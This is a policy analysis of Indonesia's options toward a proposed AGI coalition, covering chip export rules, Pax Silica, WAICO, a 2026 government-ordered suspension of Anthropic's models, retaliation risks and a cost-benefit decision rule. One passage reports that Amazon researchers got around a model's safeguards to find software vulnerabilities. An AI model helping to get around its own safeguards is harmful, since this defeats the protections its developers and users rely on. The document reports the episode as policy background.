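There is no public evidence that the Indonesian government arranged the INF deal, so it can't fairly be called Indonesian policy. The state holds only 9.6 percent of Indosat, while Qatar's Ooredoo and the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison together own 65.6 percent. CK Hutchison's stake might also concern American officials, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

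Losing access to chips would hurt projects that have nothing to do with China. In August, Indosat, Nvidia and the government opened an AI centre at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta (Tomás 2026, *Indosat, Nvidia launch AI center as telco expands AI infra*). Researchers there are developing a breath test for tuberculosis, which has more than a million new cases a year in Indonesia. They rent their computing from an Indosat service called GPU Merdeka (*merdeka* means "independent"), which Nvidia presented as computing power that belongs to the country. Indonesia legally owns the machines, but it now needs the US government's permission to add more.

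### What a host can bargain with

The case for Indonesia's bargaining power rests on electricity. If Indosat's 800 megawatts really were ready a year before any alternative, the time saved might be worth up to $4.4 billion to the companies that used it, based on the Carnegie model's estimate of the cost of delays. The site's proximity to users in Southeast Asia would add to its value.

That value disappears if another site is ready at the same time, as one in Johor often will be. Any Indonesian demand that delayed a project by months would also remove the advantage that let Indonesia make the demand.

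Indonesia can supply the site, but others have to supply nearly all the money and all the chips. At about $25 million of servers per megawatt, the rate in Indosat's purchase, filling 800 megawatts would cost around $20 billion, six times Indosat's annual revenue.

Host governments usually gain bargaining power once an investor has built something, a pattern the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can dictate terms before it digs, but afterwards it cannot take the mine away, and the government can raise the company's taxes. Indonesia's nickel smelters fit this pattern, at least in theory. AI servers fit it badly because they lose much of their value within a few years. A government that seized a data centre or changed its terms would keep the current machines but get no new ones, so the site would soon be of little use to a customer who wanted the latest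 chips.

Indonesia could threaten to buy Chinese chips instead, but Huawei has struggled to produce enough for China, and the ART discourages Indonesian companies from dealing with it. The threat would become more credible if Chinese production grew. For now, Indonesia appears to depend on Nvidia more than Nvidia depends on it. Nvidia halted deliveries to four countries within about a week of the new rule and gave no sign that it expected any of them to retaliate.

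Data centres therefore give Indonesia some power over the terms of hosting but very little over membership. It could reasonably ask for a share of each site's computing capacity for its universities, training for local engineers, and a deadline for licence decisions. In return it could offer regular inspection of customer records or a site with no Chinese tenants, which Johor may be slower to accept. Indosat would lose business, and the government would have to decide whether a promise of steadier chip deliveries was worth that loss. To gain a seat in an AGI project or access to its model weights, Indonesia would have to contribute something the coalition could not get from a neighbouring host.

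## Pax Silica and WAICO: joining China's AI body while talking to Washington

Indonesia's minerals and data-centre sites are unlikely to get it into an AGI project, but it had to give almost nothing in return for joining a Chinese AI organisation. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) while it was still talking to Washington about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Of all Indonesia's choices so far, this is the closest in subject to joining an AGI coalition. However, Indonesia was free to join both WAICO and Pax Silica, whereas an AGI coalition might not let it belong to a Chinese group as well.

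### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

The United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration in Washington, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers. They intend to cooperate on investment security, build trusted networks and data centres, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also want to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping. China fits these concerns better than any other country, although the declaration doesn't name it.

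*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) calls the declaration non-binding, and its wording supports this. The governments mostly "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and the text contains no budget, voting rule or penalty. Its main benefit is that signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. Washington's assurance in the ART is similarly weak, since it says only that the US "may" take Indonesia's cooperation into account.

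Pax Silica does not build AGI, and its members do not jointly train models, share model weights or vote on releases. The declaration mentions the most advanced AI models once, in a long list of possible areas for cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the group as the front end of an effort to promote American technology abroad. On that view, a signatory is a preferred customer and supplier rather than a part-owner.

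The group has grown quickly. India signed in February 2026 and the Philippines in April, and many more joined around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU and presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* counted 25 signatories by August. Other counts differ by one or two, partly because some include the EU or Taiwan. By late 2026 the list had reached 26 countries and the EU, but Indonesia had still not signed.

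Membership has brought few tangible results so far. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass at the June summit, a scheme to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms, that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

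### A statement that outsiders could sign

Governments that did not want to join Pax Silica could sign a less demanding document in June, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and will "explore" exporting their AI technology together. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) confirms that 35 countries and regions signed. About ten of them must have been outside Pax Silica. Bahrain was one, according to *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026).

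It is unclear whether Indonesia signed too. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported on 26 June that the State Department had published the list of signatories, and that list would settle the question. Indonesian officials do not seem to have announced a signature. Three weeks after the MLex report, the state news agency's account of Indonesia's digital ties with the United States mentioned the ART and the Pax Silica talks but no joint statement, which makes a signature less likely.

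Signing would have required few concessions from Indonesia. The statement doesn't mention overcapacity or protecting sensitive technology, and it welcomes open-source models. The promise of light regulation would have been the hardest for Jakarta, because the government's presidential regulations on AI were still unfinished.

### What WAICO is

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a response to poorer countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

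Antara News' *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026) lists all the founders. Ten are African, six are former Soviet republics including Russia, and five belong to ASEAN: Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa also signed, but no rich democracy did. Indonesia is the second most populous member after China, so it can expect more attention there than in a coalition where it would own 0.2 percent of the equity.

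China has promised WAICO's members an open-source AI platform to develop together and five years of training programmes. Indonesia has few AI engineers and could use both, though neither would give it the most advanced American models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch, which made it easier for Indonesia to take part, because its government wants the UN at the centre of AI governance.

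WAICO's governance is its vaguest part. The official accounts of the signing don't mention a voting rule, a membership fee, a duty to share data or models, or a penalty for joining a rival group. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said Indonesia could help shape WAICO's "policy direction and institutional structure" as an early member, which suggests the founders had left much of the structure for later. China will presumably have the most influence, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and is providing the platform.

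The launch still had a political message. Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, quotes Xi Jinping's call to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. He probably meant American export controls. Indonesia had promised in the ART to align with those controls, yet its minister was applauding at an event whose host apparently objected to them.

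Indonesia does not appear to have ratified the agreement. A presidential regulation would probably be enough to ratify it, unless membership turns out to require large payments or changes to Indonesian law. Until Indonesia ratifies, its commitment to WAICO is political but perhaps not legal.

### "Not necessarily at odds"

Airlangga signed for Indonesia, on what he called a direct order from Prabowo. In a written statement before he left, he said signing early showed that Indonesia would be "a principal actor, instead of a mere market" in the digital economy (Antara News, *RI to participate in China's initiative AI cooperation, WAICO*, 2026).

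Airlangga also went to Shanghai to find investors. Mainland China invested $7.5 billion in Indonesia in 2025. He planned to meet TikTok's owner ByteDance, two robot makers and the telecoms equipment company FiberHome. Indonesia may have joined WAICO partly as a courtesy to China, which was hosting his trade mission.

The day after the signing, Airlangga told reporters in Shanghai why Indonesia was dealing with both sides. He called AI "a neutral and non-political tool". Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that Indonesia "remains involved in what is called Pax Silica" and that the two schemes are "not necessarily at odds", because their orientations and priorities differ. He thought WAICO concentrated on AI as a tool, while Pax Silica promoted digital development more broadly.

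His distinction is a little strained, because Pax Silica is mainly about AI and its members want to depend less on the country that runs WAICO. But Kazakhstan, the only country in both groups, shows that he was right about the practical point. It joined Pax Silica in the week of the June summit, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Beijing accepted it as a founder anyway, and Washington has kept it in Pax Silica.

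Airlangga's remark is the last clear official statement on Indonesia's talks with Pax Silica. *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026) reported that the government still insisted a few days later that it would work with both powers. Neither side seems to have announced a date, a list of disputed terms or an end to the talks since then. Helberg's offer on 1 December to work with Indonesia on secure AI exports concerned a separate arrangement between the two countries. It might lead to an invitation to sign Pax Silica, or make one unnecessary.

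It is also unclear which side is causing the delay. Washington could be waiting for Jakarta to ratify the ART. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the State Department has admitted countries with much less to offer, including Paraguay and El Salvador. Jakarta probably sees little reason to hurry.

### Does WAICO put American technology at risk?

The analysts in Yuniar's article warn that WAICO membership could limit Indonesia's access to American AI models and proprietary technology. This warning has some basis. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the opening of the June summit that critical technologies must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). An official deciding on a chip licence might reasonably ask whether a founder of China's AI organisation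 is a trusted partner.

The November rule on AI chips is a first test of the analysts' warning and gives it little support. The rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Three of these are founding members of WAICO, but Thailand belongs to neither group and Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Kenya and South Africa are also founding members of WAICO but are not on the list. American officials chose the five because of the risk that chips would be diverted through them, and evidently paid little attention to which declarations each had signed.

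This complicates both sides' arguments. Indonesia does not seem to have lost chips because it joined WAICO, and joining Pax Silica is not why Singapore kept its chips. Pax Silica's signatories lost access to Anthropic's models in June like everyone else, and Simanjuntak writes that India afterwards asked Washington for an assurance that it would not happen again.

Model access could still be different in future, because a government deciding who may use a very powerful system will look at more than smuggling routes. WAICO's shared platform would give it a specific reason to worry. If Indonesian engineers worked on the platform with Chinese colleagues and also had access to a restricted American model, what they learned from one could easily end up in the other.

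### Did Indonesia breach Article 3.3?

Yuniar also reports a concern that Indonesia's decision may test Article 3.3 of the ART, which covers new digital trade agreements. According to that account, Jakarta must "consult" Washington first, but the agreement uses the weaker verb "communicate", which arguably lets Jakarta send a letter and proceed without waiting for the reply that consultation would require.

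Indonesia did not break this rule, because the ART was not in force in July 2026. Under customary international law, a government that has signed a treaty and still intends to ratify it should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. But joining an AI organisation hardly defeats the purpose of an agreement mostly about tariffs and market access.

It would probably fail even if the ART had been in force. A digital trade agreement normally sets rules on matters such as data flows or customs duties on downloads, and there is no sign that WAICO has any. The best counterargument is that Airlangga's ministry described joining WAICO as a follow-up to a digital economy agreement he had signed with China in 2022, and said it hoped for more high-technology investment. A determined American lawyer could argue from this that WAICO concerns trade, but would also have to show that the WAICO agreement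 jeopardised "essential U.S. interests" and that Indonesia had failed to mention it. Washington can't have been very surprised, since China had announced its plan for the organisation almost a year earlier.

The poison pill in Article 5.3 does not fit either, because it covers bilateral deals and WAICO has 29 members.

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a far better candidate for Article 3.3 because it is clearly a digital trade agreement. The region's governments finished negotiating it in May and planned to sign it in November. It probably doesn't threaten American interests, but Jakarta would still be wise to write the letter.

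The planned meeting with FiberHome looks worse for Indonesia than WAICO does. The United States put the company on its Entity List in 2020, and the ART discourages dealings with organisations on that list. Five months after the ART was signed, Indonesia's chief economic minister intended to invite FiberHome to invest. Indonesia broke no rule, because the clause was not in force and the plan was only to meet, not to sign a contract. But if FiberHome supplied Indonesian networks after ratification, Washington would have a much stronger complaint.

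The United States has not visibly punished Indonesia for joining WAICO. The tariff cap Washington proposed in November is slightly below the rate in the ART, and Helberg's offer came a week later. American officials may consider WAICO too weak to quarrel over.

### Why the Philippines and Singapore signed

The only Southeast Asian signatories of Pax Silica are the Philippines and Singapore, and they had different reasons.

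With its commitment, the Philippines got a 4,000-acre (about 16 square kilometres) Economic Security Zone on the island of Luzon, which the partners call the first "AI-native" industrial hub under Pax Silica. It also had less to lose in its relations with China. The country has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and its ships regularly clash with Chinese ones in disputed waters. In the 2026 ISEAS survey, 55 percent of Filipino respondents expected relations with China to get worse over the next three years. The Philippines was the only ASEAN country where this was the prevailing view.

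Even there, protesters marched against the zone in Manila during Independence Day celebrations in June, and the organisers objected to supplying minerals to "foreign corporations and imperialist powers". Indonesian critics used almost the same language about the Board of Peace. An American industrial zone on Sulawesi would probably provoke larger protests, because Indonesia has no alliance with the United States and many Indonesians are proud of that.

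Singapore received no zone. Simanjuntak sees its signature as a low-risk way to balance its China-leaning economy with its US-leaning security relationship. American forces already use Singapore's bases, so Beijing learned nothing new from a non-binding declaration about supply chains. Singapore also has a large chip industry, which gives it a direct interest in how the group organises those supply chains.

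Neither reason applies well to Indonesia. It has no American bases that would make a signature look routine, and it had already obtained what it most wanted from Washington by negotiating alone. The ART dealt with tariffs and minerals. On 18 February, the day before he signed it, Prabowo watched the signing of a semiconductor development agreement. The Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs' *Kesepakatan Ekosistem Semikonduktor dengan Amerika Serikat Percepat Transformasi Industri Teknologi Tinggi Indonesia* (2026) values the agreement's first stage at $4.89 billion, with a possible $26.7 billion to follow. Sums announced on presidential visits often shrink later, but the deal shows that Indonesia could attract American chip projects without joining Pax Silica.

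Simanjuntak concludes that signing Pax Silica makes most sense for a country that gets something from it that a bilateral deal cannot provide. Most of Southeast Asia gets the investment and market access without signing, and avoids appearing to side with Washington. Malaysia has acted much as Indonesia has. It signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, helped to found WAICO and has stayed out of Pax Silica. The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Malaysia in late November as determined to remain neutral. Indonesia's choice therefore owes less to Prabowo's personality than his critics might think.

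Some Indonesians see neutrality as a bargaining asset. Jailani wants Indonesia to claim the neutral position in the chip war and use it to obtain technology. Helberg would be hard to persuade, since he has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. But the EU signed while defending its own sovereignty, so countries evidently don't have to share his view to join.

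Indonesia could also try to bargain through ASEAN. *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) described the region in September as caught between the two initiatives. Simanjuntak suggests that a united ASEAN might get technology transfer, domestic mineral processing, or notice before Washington restricts a model, all of which Indonesia would like. But Simanjuntak doubts that this will happen, because Indonesia and the Philippines hold most of the region's critical minerals and each has good reason to make its own deal, as Indonesia did in February.

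### If a coalition demanded exclusivity

A sceptic in Washington could conclude from the dates that Jakarta leans towards Beijing whenever the subject is AI. Indonesia joined the Chinese organisation on the day it opened for signature, but it still has not signed the non-binding Pax Silica declaration a year after the first summit.

Indonesia's commitments to the two powers differ so much in weight that counting memberships is misleading. Its detailed treaty with Washington commits it to end-use checks on chips, investment screening and cooperation on export controls, while the agreement it signed on China's AI body has few known duties. If either government has reason to complain about the balance, it is probably China's. Jakarta seems to prefer to make its serious promises to the United States in bilateral agreements, where they look like trade policy, and to avoid groups whose name alone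 suggests a side.

This is a useful precedent for a loose coalition such as the network Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose. Indonesia would probably keep talking, contribute to projects that suited it and put off signing anything that brought it no particular benefit. An offer comparable to the Philippine zone, such as a guaranteed supply of computing power, might persuade it to sign. A coalition with real access to AGI would have far more to offer than Pax Silica does, so Jakarta's lack of enthusiasm for a supply-chain declaration does not mean it would turn down an AGI coalition.

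The case is much weaker evidence about a coalition that demanded exclusivity, because neither group asked Indonesia to choose in 2026. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Airlangga could say that the schemes were not at odds because nobody in Washington or Beijing had publicly contradicted him. He could not say that about an AGI coalition that barred its members from AI projects with China, and the WAICO episode doesn't show what he would say instead.

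Indonesia would lose little materially by leaving WAICO today, since the shared platform is still only a promise. The political harm would be greater, because a founding member that left at Washington's request would be publicly taking a side, whereas it could have declined to join quietly. The many Indonesian companies that depend on China would worry about how it would respond. Both the material and political harm will grow once universities and ministries build services on Chinese open-source models and thousands of Indonesians have gone through the training.

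WAICO could create problems for Indonesia even if it stayed outside the coalition. Indonesia cannot come near Forethought's training limit for non-members on its own, but China could, and China has invited WAICO's members to develop AI with it. If Indonesian engineers contributed to a very large Chinese model, the coalition would have to decide whether Indonesia had taken part in training it. Jakarta should want to know the answer before the platform opens, because its good standing with the coalition could depend on that decision.

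## Full member, associate or outsider: Indonesia's options compared

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has made Indonesia choose between Washington and Beijing, but full membership of an AGI coalition might. The table below compares full membership with Indonesia's other options. The first column assumes terms like Forethought's, and the other columns are estimates based mostly on what Washington and Jakarta have agreed to before.

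| | Full member | Associate member | Bilateral deals | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and compute | The best models and frontier chips | Restricted models run on members' servers, some chips | Whatever each contract grants | Open models, Chinese suppliers, public services |
| Vote | Yes, but too small to block much | None, or advisory | None | None |
| Money | About $10 billion for a board seat | A small fee, or minerals and sites | Paid deal by deal | No fee, perhaps a small free share of profits |
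| Freedom to deal with China | Possibly no AI trade at all | Limits on shared sites and staff | Limits only where a contract sets them | Almost complete |
| Security duties | Vetting, secrecy laws, inspections | Chip tracking, customer records | End-use checks like those in the ART | A cap on training very large models |
| Political cost at home | High | Moderate, with complaints about second-class status | Low to moderate | Low, unless Indonesia falls behind |
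| What the coalition gains | A large developing democracy as co-owner | Most of the legitimacy, plus minerals and sites | Minerals and sites | Nothing |
| What the coalition risks | Leaked secrets, slower decisions | Smaller leaks, some resentment | Indonesia sells the same things to China | Indonesia builds on Chinese AI |

As a full member, Indonesia would give up a lot for a vote that could seldom block a decision. As an associate, it would have no vote but would keep most of its business with China, though it would have no say if the members later tightened the rules. The coalition would probably also prefer Indonesia as an associate, but Indonesia's experience with the Board of Peace suggests that Indonesians notice when a foreign body is more interested in listing their country as a participant than in hearing its views.

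### A rule for deciding

Indonesia should join if

p × B − C > H

B is the value of the access the coalition promises, minus any membership fee, counting only what Indonesia could not otherwise buy or download. p is the probability that the coalition keeps its promise. C is the cost of Chinese retaliation and of lost control over Indonesia's own technology rules. H is the value of the hedging benefits Indonesia would lose by joining, such as cheap Chinese equipment and the chance to use one offer to bargain for a better one. B, C and H are in billions of dollars a year.

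The same test applies to associate membership or a bilateral deal, with different numbers. If several options pass, the best is the one that passes by the largest margin.

Nobody can measure B today. If AGI does nearly all intellectual work, access could be worth a large part of Indonesia's economy. But if good open models follow within months, the coalition's promise of access would add little. There is better evidence about p and C.

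### June 2026: cut off without warning

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend their software.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

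The US government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but if it is right, Washington cut off its allies over a capability that a Chinese model already had.

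On 26 June the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

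India had joined Pax Silica four months earlier, but membership did not protect it. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in its IT ministry, raised the matter at the group's June summit. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, quotes him as saying American officials had mentioned that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He called this an assurance, but it seems to have been only spoken. India's government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

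The European Union had even more reason to feel misled. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked access within days. The European Commission replied that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

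Yet the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the order was still in force. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that governments had concluded they should join, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

Even Britain, which Forethought would make a founder, had a similar experience in September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration wanted to examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before British government testers saw them. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

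### How far Indonesia could trust the promise

An 18-day outage removes about 5 percent of a year's access, so p would be around 0.95 if nothing worse ever happened. The greater danger is a long cut-off when access matters most.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that the United States and Britain would keep working together on atomic energy after the Second World War. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, passed a law that banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

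The 2026 restrictions broke no treaty, because the foreign users were customers of private companies. A ratified agreement with penalties would raise p. But Indonesia has less influence in Washington than Britain does, and Nvidia has halted shipments to Indonesia with no announced end date.

Indonesia could ask for terms that make a sudden cut-off less likely, such as the advance notice that Simanjuntak suggests ASEAN could seek. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, so that everyone applies similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Washington would be unlikely to promise notice in an emergency, since a warning would give a thief or a hostile user time to act, but it might agree to keep older models running, as Anthropic did in June.

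### What Chinese retaliation might cost

China has punished two countries whose economies were then about as large as Indonesia's is now. One was South Korea, which agreed in July 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China objected that the radar could look into its territory. After Lotte gave up land for the system, Chinese inspectors closed most of the company's supermarkets in China, and travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Chinese visitor numbers fell by almost half in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, put that year's losses at about 0.5 percent of GDP. The two governments agreed to mend relations in October 2017, and South Korea kept the system.

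Australia angered Beijing in April 2020 by calling for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of the country's coal, timber and lobster. In September 2021 Australia's treasurer estimated that exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion in a year, while sales of the same goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Wine makers suffered much more than coal miners, because they had no other market of that size. China did not restrict iron ore, because its steel mills needed it. It had lifted most of the restrictions on other goods by the end of 2024.

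Beijing would probably spare Indonesian nickel for the same reason. It could turn away coal and palm oil, discourage tourists from visiting Bali, or hold back new investment. Indonesia would have more trouble replacing Chinese investors than Australia had reselling coal. Its budget deficit is also close to the legal limit of 3 percent of GDP, so the government could do little to help companies that lost business. If the damage matched South Korea's 0.5 percent of GDP, it would be about $7 billion a year.

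China does not punish every tie to the United States. It accepted Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, into WAICO. It would probably tolerate Indonesia as an associate member if Indonesia kept buying Chinese technology. Full membership in a project meant to beat China to AGI would look much more like South Korea's decision to host the THAAD missile defense system, which China punished with economic retaliation.

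### The rule with numbers

The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the $7 billion, which is a rough transfer from the South Korean case.

Suppose full membership requires Indonesia to end its AI dealings with China. If B is 20 (about 1.4 percent of Indonesia's GDP), p is 0.6, C is 9 (7 for retaliation and 2 for lost autonomy) and H is 6, then p × B − C = 0.6 × 20 − 9 = 3. This is less than H, so Indonesia should decline.

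Any one of these changes would reverse the answer:

- p rises above 0.75, because Washington accepts binding limits on cutting members off.
- B rises above 25, because the coalition's models pull far ahead of anything Indonesia could get elsewhere.
- C falls below 6, because China retaliates less than it did against South Korea, or for a shorter time.
- H falls below 3, because the coalition lets members keep most of their AI trade with China.

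The third change is quite plausible. If China retaliated for four years out of ten, roughly as long as it did against Australia, the average cost would be 2.8 a year instead of 7. C would fall to 4.8, and 12 − 4.8 = 7.2, which is more than 6. A government that looked ten years ahead would then join. A president whose term ends in 2029 might not, because he would face the retaliation and his successors would get much of the benefit.

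For associate membership, suppose B is only 12 because access is restricted, C is 2, and H is 2 because Indonesia keeps most of its Chinese ties. The result is 0.6 × 12 − 2 = 5.2, which is more than 2, so Indonesia should accept. It should accept even if it trusts Washington much less, as long as p is above one third. Full membership requires p above three quarters, so doubts about Washington's reliability are a much stronger argument against full membership than against associate membership.

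A bilateral deal with B at 6 and C and H at 1 each also passes, but its margin is 1.6, compared with 3.2 for associate membership. The bilateral deal would be better if associate access were worth less than about 9.3. This may be how Jakarta sees Pax Silica.

One weakness of the rule is that it uses averages, while a government may care most about the worst case, such as hospitals losing a system they depend on, or Indonesia having no access when its competitors do. Another is that its terms affect one another. If Washington becomes less reliable, p falls and H rises, because a second supplier is worth more when the first may disappear. Andi Widjajanto, a former head of Indonesia's National Resilience Institute, makes a similar case for H in *Beyond the code* (2025). He writes that being free and active meant avoiding military alliances in 1955, but now means not depending on one country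 for technology.

### The coalition's reasons for caution

The coalition would have to weigh Indonesia's legitimacy and resources against the risk of a leak. Suppose each of nine members has a 2 percent chance a year of losing an important secret, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. A tenth member with the same 2 percent risk would raise the total to about 18 percent, while one with a 10 percent risk would raise it to about 25 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show that a new member's security matters far more than the number of members.

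Indonesia's record would worry a security reviewer. In June 2024 ransomware disabled a temporary national data centre in Surabaya and disrupted more than 200 government agencies. Most of the data had no backup. The attack was not espionage, and a dedicated AI site could have much better protection, but the coalition would want to see that protection before sharing anything sensitive.

Secrets can also leak through trusted allies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to the American laboratory at Los Alamos as part of the British team. A coalition that excluded Indonesia over the risk of espionage would still have to guard against spies from its founding members.

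Slower decisions are a weaker objection to full membership, since the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need the agreement of six of Forethought's nine founders. If Indonesia were a tenth founder, they would need seven of ten, so blocking one would still take four objectors. Full membership would add one possible objector and some delay while Jakarta consulted its ministries, whereas associate status would add neither.

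WAICO membership alone does not give China access to the coalition's research, because members have no known duty to share it. But engineers who worked on both the coalition's research and WAICO's shared platform could carry ideas between them, and counting chips would not reveal this. The coalition could bar anyone who sees its research from working on the platform, perhaps for a year or two afterwards. Such a ban would be hard on Indonesia, which has few AI engineers, and Jakarta would want compensation, such as places to train more of them.

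### Graded access, separate sites and shared benefits

Anthropic's two models show how graded access can work. Both are built on the same underlying model, but the public version has extra filters that block dangerous requests and pass them to an older model. Customers use it over the internet without holding the weights. A coalition could give Indonesia's universities and companies a filtered version and let a few vetted specialists use a stronger one.

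*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for grading access in this way. Its main concern is accountability, meaning who sets the grades, by what published criteria, and what a country can do if it thinks its grade is wrong. The White House's "trusted partners" scheme has not inspired confidence on this point. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to join but confused about it.

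A country's grade can also become permanent. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns of a system that gives different countries different versions of the same American AI. Indonesians would resent a deliberately weakened version, and RUSI expects such restrictions to push developing countries towards open Chinese models. A coalition that kept Indonesia's grade too low could therefore lose the country as a user. Indonesia should ask for written criteria and a date for reviewing its grade.

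Indonesia could set aside one data centre for coalition work, with vetted staff, no Chinese equipment and no Chinese tenants, and carry on as before elsewhere. Because Indosat rented its Nvidia chips to a Shanghai company, the coalition would insist on seeing the customer records. It would also have to decide whether to store model weights at the site. Keeping them in a founding country and sending only the models' answers to Jakarta would be safer for the coalition, but Indonesia would have no control if the connection were switched off.

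The coalition could also share benefits without giving Indonesia any sensitive access. It might send money, medicines discovered with AI's help, or forecasts of floods and aftershocks. Money alone would probably disappoint. If the project paid out all of a $1 trillion annual profit, Indonesia's free 0.2 percent share would be $2 billion, or about $7 per Indonesian. Most of B would have to come from using the technology, so Jakarta should bargain harder over guaranteed computing time than over dividends.

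### When waiting pays

Waiting is valuable because Indonesia would learn more about p before making a commitment that is hard to reverse. In the full-membership example, suppose p is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal odds, and two years of watching Washington would reveal which. Joining today is a bad bet because the average p is still 0.6. If Indonesia waits and p turns out to be 0.9, joining yields 18 − 9 = 9, which beats H by 3. If p turns out to be 0.3, Indonesia stays out and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 1.5 a year after the two years are over.

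This calculation assumes that the offer stays open on the same terms. International bodies often favour those who come first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a bomb before 1967, and the BRICS bank guarantees its founders a majority of the votes. Forethought's plan lets countries buy in later, but by then the founders would have written the rules, and companies could have bought much of the remaining equity.

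Other countries may already be writing some of the rules without Indonesia. In mid-November 2026 the United States and several partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* describes it as a Pax Silica document that sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* lists eight partners rather than nine. If the working groups agree on how to vet staff or secure a data centre, a future coalition could easily adopt their standards, and Indonesia would have to meet rules it did not help draft.

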